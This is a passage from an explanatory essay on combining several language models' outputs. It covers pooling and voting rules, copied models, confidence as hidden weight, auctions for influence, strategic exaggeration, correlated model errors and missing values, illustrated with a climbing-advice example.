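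## Weights, copied models and overconfidence

Adding every party's favourite answer to the list doesn't determine how much each party counts. A party can gain influence because a developer runs a second model on its behalf, because training has made its model more confident, or because someone pays for a larger weight. None of this changes what the party values. In the climbing example, removing model B or halving model C's temperature is enough to change several of the winners:

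| Rule | All three models | Without B | C at half temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per model | GO | GO and STOP tie | GO |
| Linear pool | STOP | STOP | STOP |
| Logarithmic pool or product | GUIDE | STOP | STOP |
| Minimum | TRAIN | TRAIN | STOP |

### Copies

A merging rule is independent of clones for voters if adding an exact copy of a model never changes the result. (Social choice theorists usually apply the term "independence of clones" to copies of candidates, such as the extra wordings of STOP.) The minimum and maximin have this property because repeating a number in a list doesn't change the lowest number. Equal-weight averages, the product, the Nash product and one vote per model don't.

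Linear pooling picks STOP throughout the table, but if the developer adds a third copy of A, GO rises to .288 and STOP falls to .230, so GO wins. With the product of experts, it would take 26 copies of A for GO to win, because C gives GO so little probability. The Nash lottery returns GUIDE 47% of the time with one autonomy model and 69% with two. Copies can also undermine consensus sampling, whose guarantee assumes that enough of the models are safe.

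Independence of clones isn't always desirable. The output of a rule that treats models alike and ignores copies can depend only on which distributions are present, not on how many models share each one. That seems right for two prompts that one developer wrote for the same purpose, but wrong if each model represents a different person, because a thousand people with the same view would count as one.

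A developer can often deal with copies by dividing one weight among them. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing a model with several others leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged if the new models divide the original's weight and their own logarithmic pool reproduces the original. For example, if A and B are identical and get a quarter each while C gets half, the result is the same as pooling A and C with half each. Linear pooling has the matching property for arithmetic averages. The product of experts doesn't, because every added model gets an exponent of one.

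Near-copies are harder because someone has to decide how similar two models must be to share a weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes a gradual method for redundant items in benchmarks. The method draws a neighbourhood of a chosen radius around each item, then splits the vote of every point in these neighbourhoods equally among the items within that radius of the point.

Suppose three models lie on a line at 0, 0.5 and 10, and the radius is 1. The first two neighbourhoods mostly overlap, and the weights are .28, .28 and .44. If the first two models were identical, the weights would be .25, .25 and .50. A follow-up, *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), points out that if a model's close neighbour has a copy, the neighbour and its copy share the reduction they cause in the model's weight, so each may reduce it by less than a more distant neighbour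 does.

The method still needs a measure of distance. If that measure compares the models' answers, two communities that happen to agree will look like copies and lose half their weight. Comparing the models' origins is probably better, but this only works if the developer knows them.

### Confidence as hidden weight

Halving C's temperature squares its probabilities and rescales them, which gives GO .0002, GUIDE .010, TRAIN .032 and STOP .958. C's single vote doesn't change, but under the minimum rule TRAIN now scores .032, below the .05 that A and B give STOP, so STOP wins.

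In the product of experts, halving a model's temperature has exactly the same effect as adding a copy of it, because both square its contribution. More generally, suppose a logarithmic pool contains $n$ copies of a model, each with weight $w$ and temperature $T$, and ideal training used a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The model's reward then enters the pool with the coefficient

$$\frac{n\,w}{T\,\beta}$$

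A settings page would usually show users only the weight $w$. Doubling the number of copies, halving the temperature or halving the training penalty changes the coefficient as much as doubling $w$ does, but users would not see those changes on such a page.

Training often makes models' probabilities more concentrated. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor", the exponential of a model's average entropy per token, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, models with instruction tuning and preference training had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer, the drop could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. On the same scale, halving C's temperature reduces its effective number of answers from 2.1 to 1.2. This is proportionally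 smaller than most of the drops in the paper, though the paper's figures are per token.

Suppose one model gives one opening a probability of 95%, and eleven others each spread their probability evenly over the same twelve alternatives. The linear pool still ranks the first model's opening highest, because the eleven models' probabilities for each alternative add up to only 92% (11 × 8.3%). Training may therefore give a model the most extra influence over the opening, which shapes the rest of the answer.

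How much a model concentrates its probability on a few answers depends on technical choices in training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common training algorithm, makes entropy collapse, while the alternatives DAPO and GSPO tend to preserve it. Even the number format used in training makes a difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training reinforces answers that did well, the model tries fewer alternatives, and training then reinforces the same answers again. In one run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. That run didn't combine models, but if it had, training one of them for longer would have changed how much influence each model had on the result.

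Extra confidence helps a model more under some rules than others. If a system samples from a linear pool, C determines a third of the draws however confident it is, and its confidence only affects which answers it gives in those draws. Under the Nash lottery, halving C's temperature changes the result from 69% GUIDE and 31% STOP to 62% GO and 38% STOP. C, the safety model, now gives GUIDE so little probability that the lottery drops this compromise. As a result, C's added confidence leads the system to tell the climber to go alone in most cases.

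Some rules are unaffected by both copied models and overconfidence. For example, a system could have each model rank the answers, then pick the answer whose worst rank is best. Changing a model's temperature doesn't change its ranking, and a copied model only repeats a ranking that is already included. In the climbing example, GUIDE and TRAIN tie, each with a worst rank of third. However, the rule ignores how many parties favour an answer and how strongly they favour it, and adding an option can change the result by moving other answers down the rankings.

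### Who sets the weights

A developer can set explicit weights, a user can set them with a slider, or they can be based on accuracy on test questions or on money. When nobody wants to choose, the usual default is to weight models equally, which does not necessarily treat people or values equally. Equal weights over every model on a public leaderboard would favour whichever base model people had adapted most often.

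In the climbing example, equal weights give autonomy two thirds of the total weight because the developer wrote two autonomy prompts. If the two values counted equally, C would get half. If C represents six rescue volunteers and A and B together represent one climber, weighting by number of people would give C 86%. Counting people over the long run might reverse that, because thousands of climbers could ask the chatbot for each rescue team that serves them.

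How much this matters depends on the rule:

| Winner | C's weight in the linear pool | C's weight in the logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| GO | below 30.0% | below 3.8% |
| GUIDE | 30.0% to 30.3% | 3.8% to 45.3% |
| TRAIN | never | 45.3% to 46.5% |
| STOP | above 30.3% | above 46.5% |

Taking the top answer from a linear pool almost always selects one side's favourite, and C's equal share of 33% is close to the point where the winner changes. The logarithmic pool selects the compromise over a wide range of weights, which gives a developer who is unsure about the weights some reason to prefer it here, although the pattern depends on these particular numbers.

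A scorer's weight may also differ from its actual share of influence. In *Swiss-Knife*, a scorer's influence on the raw totals is its weight times the spread of its scores. The spreads were .0050 for harmlessness, .0035 for helpfulness and .0008 for honesty, so equal weights of a third implied shares of 52%, 39% and 9%. The honesty rating was .660 with rescaling and .414 without it, while safety hardly differed.

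Even after rescaling, users had little control. The correlation between the weight they would set for a value and the rating for that value was .21, which wasn't statistically significant. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty rating of .649, lower than the .694 from two mixed settings. Seven settings make for a weak test, but the results suggest that developers should measure what a slider does before saying it gives users a choice.

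### Bidding for influence

Dütting and colleagues describe an advertising auction that merges the advertisers' models one token at a time, using their bids as weights and charging them for their influence on each token.

They want the auction to meet two conditions:

- Payment monotonicity: if an advertiser compares two possible bids, the one that costs more must produce the distribution it prefers, and vice versa.
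- Consistent aggregation: if one bid gives an advertiser a better distribution than another bid against some set of rivals' bids, it must never give a worse one against any other set.

They prove that any auction meeting both conditions is equivalent to one with a monotone merging rule, in which a higher bid never gives an advertiser a worse distribution. Any two payments can be compared because they are numbers, so if payments follow preferences, an advertiser must be able to compare any two distributions its bids could produce. Consistency keeps this ranking the same whatever the rivals bid. The designer can then relabel the bids in that order, so that higher bids always mean better distributions.

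Whether a rule is monotone depends on what advertisers prefer. Linear pooling is monotone under Dütting and colleagues' cautious assumption, under which a distribution is better for an advertiser only if every token's probability is closer to its value in the advertiser's own distribution, without overshooting it. When an advertiser raises its bid, every token's probability in the pool moves the same fraction of the way towards its value in that advertiser's model, so none overshoots.

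Logarithmic pooling can give a token more probability than any advertiser wants. In the paper's example, one advertiser's model gives three tokens probabilities of (.5, .4, .1) and the other's gives (.5, .1, .4). With equal bids, the linear pool is (.5, .25, .25), but the logarithmic pool is (.56, .22, .22). Both advertisers want the first token half the time, and they would get that if either one bid nothing. When both bid, the logarithmic pool shifts probability to the token they agree on.

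This failure is mild, because the first advertiser's higher bid also moves the probabilities of the other two tokens closer to what it wants. Under the cautious assumption, the two distributions are therefore not comparable. If the advertiser instead wants to maximize the training objective, reward minus the KL penalty, a higher bid in a logarithmic pool can only help it, because the pool's divergence from the advertiser's model shrinks as the advertiser's weight grows. Dütting and colleagues also consider the rule reasonable for advertisers with such preferences.

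A monotone rule also allows a version of the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose an advertiser's model gives "beach" a probability of .9, its rival's gives it .3, and both bid 1, so the linear pool gives it .6. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "beach" if the number is below .6. If the number is .5, the advertiser pays .5, the lowest bid that would have raised the word's probability to .5. If the number is below .3, the word would have appeared even without the advertiser's bid, so the advertiser pays nothing.

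Paying for influence makes sense for advertising space, but in the climbing system it would give a poorly funded mountain rescue charity little say over advice that endangers its volunteers.

### Exaggeration

In the auction, Dütting and colleagues assume that the advertisers' models are public and that advertisers act strategically only in their bids. They doubt that anyone could usefully misreport a model's preferences token by token, since it is hard to predict how changing one probability will affect the finished text. But an advertiser can exaggerate its preferences without predicting anything, by lowering its model's temperature.

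If C's utilities in the climbing example equal its original probabilities, honest reporting under linear pooling gives C an expected utility of .274. This rises to .315 if its sponsor halves C's temperature, and to .324 if C reports STOP with certainty. If A and B also exaggerate as much as they can, the system returns GO two thirds of the time and STOP one third, and never returns a compromise. C's expected utility is then .263, less than when all three models reported honestly.

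Exaggeration is even more effective under logarithmic pooling, where C could veto everything except STOP by giving everything else a tiny probability. If A did the same to everything except GO, the result would depend on which model's probabilities were closer to zero.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that only a narrow class of rules removes this incentive. His theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a lottery over the options. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. He showed that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ranking or always choose between the same two options. If there are at least three options, and the rule must never return one that everybody ranks below another, the only strategyproof kind of rule is random dictatorship, in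 the strict form that always returns the drawn voter's favourite.

Aanund Hylland later extended the result to ballots that report utilities, so switching from rankings to probabilities doesn't avoid it. For the climbing models, random dictatorship gives GO two thirds of the time and STOP one third. Linear pooling produces the same lottery when every model exaggerates. Guaranteeing honesty therefore means never choosing GUIDE, although both sides might prefer it to the gamble. Random dictatorship also doesn't stop copying from changing the odds, because another copy of A would raise the chance of GO to three quarters.

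One response is to tolerate a small incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to influence a model's training. It calls a method $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting. In the climbing example, C alone can gain .05 under linear pooling, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least that large.

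Exaggeration is a realistic worry when outside groups supply the models. It is less of a worry when a single developer writes all the prompts, though the developer could still favour one value by accident.

### Ten models that count as two

Even models from different companies can behave like partial copies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics,

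$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was .39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Ten would also be worth about 2.2, and no number of equally correlated models could exceed 2.6.

This weakens the jury argument for majorities. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Standard methods of giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

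Other measurements from 2025 and 2026 point the same way:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of 71 models were both wrong on a four-option question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random errors would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
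- *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6 votes when they checked product data. Errors had a correlation of .53 within a model family and .34 across families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single judge.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of .77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models. For human forecasters, the usual range is .1 to .3.
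- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The number of effective votes depends on the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026) point out in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that if people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, counting errors treats the two less popular labels alike. They therefore also compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the human answers. On that measure, 32 models matched the human distribution about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. This is still very low, and it is probably the more relevant figure for a system meant to represent a population.

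Li and colleagues also tried starting with the five or seven most accurate models and swapping at most two for less accurate but less redundant ones. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose slightly too.

### Values that no model holds

In the Colombian test, some model usually had the right answer, but the vote didn't select it. On questions about values, the answer may not be among the models' responses at all. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models everyday dilemmas in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or tradition. They counted how often each model chose each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' counts was at least .99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −.79 to .98.

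Some of the variation among people is noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered 15,000 under five different prompts. The models also matched the average person closely, with a correlation of .99. So they may represent the average person reasonably well, but pooling all ten would add almost nothing about people who differ from that average.

Evidence from open-ended writing is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and reports that different families often write strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study had no human answers for comparison, and that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas would also pass its similarity threshold. But they found a lot of repetition themselves. When 15 newer models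 each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. (Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics.)

Merging can't supply a value that every model lacks. Suppose every model gives a secular reply at least 50 times the probability of a religious one. Then every rule in the power-mean family does too, whatever non-negative weights the developer chooses. This is because raising any model's probability never lowers the power mean, and multiplying all the probabilities by 50 multiplies the mean by 50. Multiplying the probabilities from three such models raises the ratio to at least 125,000. Voting doesn't help either, because a weighted vote over the models' top answers can only return an answer that some model gave, as Rozza and colleagues note. Negative weights can reverse a preference that the models share, but the developer needs information from outside the pool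 to know which preference to reverse.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a large gap between the replies people prefer and the replies models write. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies to everyday prompts, and compared the choices with what 21 models wrote by default. In every country, many people preferred replies that expressed traditional values or put security first. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their positions covered only 41% of the human preferences. When a model wrote four separate replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one put security first 30% of the time.

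The models could express these values when prompted. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Replies from one model prompted this way were much more useful for teaching a model to follow any of these values than ordinary replies from 21 models. The instruction didn't name any values, and about half the sets of four still had no reply that put security first. To represent a particular community reliably, a developer would probably have to notice that it was missing, then name its values in a prompt or train a model on its members' views.
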